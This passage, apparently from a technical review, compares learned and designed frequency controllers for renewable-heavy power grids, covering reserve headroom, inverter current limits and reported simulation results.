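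If the sun allows 25 GW and solar plants hold back 2.5 GW as a reserve, they give up 2.5 GWh of generation every hour. Clouds that reduce the available output by 10% remove the whole reserve without changing the plants' actual output. Frequency does not change either, so a controller that measures only frequency cannot detect that its guarantee no longer holds. If the clouds thicken, output falls, and the plants cause a disturbance that they can no longer correct. Proofs that treat W and U as separate fixed sets do not account for this link between disturbance and reserve unless the designer chooses both sets for the worst weather.

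Grid faults can also reduce headroom. *Convexity and Optimal Online Control of Grid-Interfacing Converters with Current Limits* (2026) simulates a 17% drop in grid voltage. The drop shrank the range of power and voltage the inverter could deliver, and a droop controller became unstable and oscillated around the edge of this range. If current is the limiting factor and terminal voltage falls by the same 17%, 3 GW of inverters can deliver about 2.49 GW, slightly less than the example needs.

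Inverters that respond wrongly weaken the guarantee in two ways, because their power is subtracted from U and added to W. In the example, 0.25 GW of such inverters, a twelfth of the total, would use up the entire margin. Trodden and colleagues study this problem for attackers who inject false control signals. If an attack is large enough, the operator cannot keep the system safe even after detecting it.

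Mo and Liu consider it reasonable to assume sufficient capacity, because grid operators already hold reserves for sudden changes. This assumption is fair for an average day, but in August 2019 the British operator's reserves covered only the loss it had planned for. In Mo and Liu's step test, net load rises by 80, 50 and 70 MW in the three areas. If each area starts in the middle of its permitted range, its step uses all of its headroom.

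Reserves must also be in the right place, as the saturation test of the local inverter filter showed. An operator could publish the headroom in each region every few minutes, and the filters could recompute their safe sets from that data. If no safe set existed, the operator would know before a disturbance and could buy more reserve or reduce the largest possible loss.

### Does learning find better controllers?

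The extra complexity of safe reinforcement learning is justified only if it improves on controllers that engineers design directly. In the most direct comparison, from November 2025, Nadeem and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning algorithm and a Lyapunov-based design on the same task in the 9-bus and 39-bus systems, where wind and solar supplied 63% and 67% of the power. Both controllers act on top of the existing primary control and adjust the voltage and power targets of all plants. The table gives the reported deviations in average frequency, converted to hertz.

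| Grid and disturbance | Existing control only | Lyapunov design | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus, load +70% | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 9-bus, load −50% | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 9-bus, load +60%, sunlight −10% | 1.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 39-bus, load +0.3% | 0.16 | 0.0008 | 0.0011 |
| 39-bus, load −0.1% | 0.06 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 39-bus, load +4%, sunlight −10% | 0.47 | 0.011 | 0.013 |

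The two methods performed almost equally well, with the Lyapunov design slightly better in four of the six cases. Computing the Lyapunov design took 2.2 seconds for the 9-bus system and 53.2 seconds for the 39-bus system, while reinforcement learning took 6.28 and 8.32 hours. An operator could therefore redesign the Lyapunov controller whenever the mix of running plants changed, but inertia would change again before a policy finished retraining.

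Nadeem and colleagues removed the nonlinear layers from the actor, so the learned controller is linear too, and both methods search for the same kind of gain matrix K. The comparison therefore does not test what neural networks do best. They also used control theory to help the learning algorithm, starting with negative gains and giving the critic the quadratic form that theory predicts. Reinforcement learning might have taken longer without this help, but a nonlinear network might also have found a better controller.

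The Lyapunov design needs accurate matrices for the grid, and engineers must recalculate them after every large change. The learning method avoids this but depends on its simulator, because it trains on random states and random actions that no operator would allow on a real grid. For the 39-bus system, training can run for up to 5,000 episodes of 300 steps, at 0.3 seconds per step, which amounts to about five days of simulated operation.

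The Lyapunov guarantee is also narrower than Nadeem and colleagues suggest. Their proof treats the nonlinear part of the grid as an outside disturbance, so it does not establish stability for the full nonlinear model. As printed, the main matrix inequality has no solution, because one of its diagonal blocks is zero but must be negative. The software presumably solved a corrected version. Neither method guarantees that frequency stays within limits or accounts for communication delays.

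### The best case for designed control

Mo and Liu's controller, from September 2025, can restore frequency without any training, because it calculates every action from an explicit formula. When frequency started at 49.8 Hz, outside the permitted band, the controller brought it back inside in about three seconds. An earlier design that also minimizes generation cost but has no safety layer recovered more slowly and did not enforce the limits during the disturbance.

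The test model assumes that generators deliver the commanded power instantly. Real governors and turbines take time to respond, and a late action could let frequency cross its limit. A learned policy would face the same delay, but training on a model that includes it could teach the policy to act earlier. Mo and Liu say that controllers of their type sacrifice some performance during the disturbance, before the grid reaches its new steady state.

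### The best case for learning

Learning could help most where the best response is not proportional to the disturbance. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, from November 2026, gives an example. Its optimizer finds the smallest amount of wind-turbine support that keeps frequency above 59.5 Hz. A neural network could copy the optimizer for disturbances of different sizes, while a linear controller could copy it for only one.

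In the simulated microgrid, a 0.75 MW imbalance lowered frequency by about 0.65 Hz without support. If the drop is proportional to the imbalance, a 0.58 MW imbalance lowers frequency by 0.5 Hz, which is just within the limit, and needs no support. Frequency would fall 0.06 Hz past the limit at 0.65 MW and 0.15 Hz past it at 0.75 MW. The excess that the turbine has to prevent therefore more than doubles when the imbalance grows by 15%. A linear controller's response grows only in proportion to the disturbance, so it must provide either too much support in small disturbances or too little in large ones.

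This argument is more about energy use than safety. In the linear model, a controller strong enough for the largest disturbance also keeps frequency above the limit in smaller ones, though it uses more energy than necessary. The paper's conclusion that linear feedback is safe only for a fixed disturbance is therefore too strong. Using less energy still matters for wind turbines, because the extra energy comes from their rotors, which slow down and have to recover afterwards.

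The network also needs only local measurements and doesn't need to know the value of the disturbance, whereas Mo and Liu's controller needs the net load in its area. In a test with two diesel generators, each paired with its own wind turbine and network, both generators stayed above the limit without exchanging data.

The same experiments show why the network needs a stability condition. A linear controller trained to copy the optimizer without this condition kept frequency above the limit at first, but then the oscillations grew, whereas frequency settled when the condition was included. The neural network slightly violated the frequency limit in some runs. The paper argues that these violations would not normally trigger load-shedding relays, which act only after a delay, and that engineers could train with a stricter limit.

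Tabas and Zhang make a broader case for learning behind a safety filter. The invariant set has to allow for arbitrary disturbances within the bounds, but a policy trained afterwards can adapt to the ones that occur. It can also minimize costs for which no linear controller is optimal. For example, if each megawatt of battery power costs the same, the best policy may ignore small deviations, whereas a linear controller responds to all of them.

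The measured savings are modest or hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues' 11% is probably the fairest figure, since they optimized the competing droop controller for the same objective, whereas Yuan and colleagues' 47% is relative to hand-picked settings. A more informative experiment would compare a learned policy, a well-tuned nonlinear rule and a predictive controller behind the same safety filter, with the same headroom and the same errors in inertia, but none of these studies ran one.
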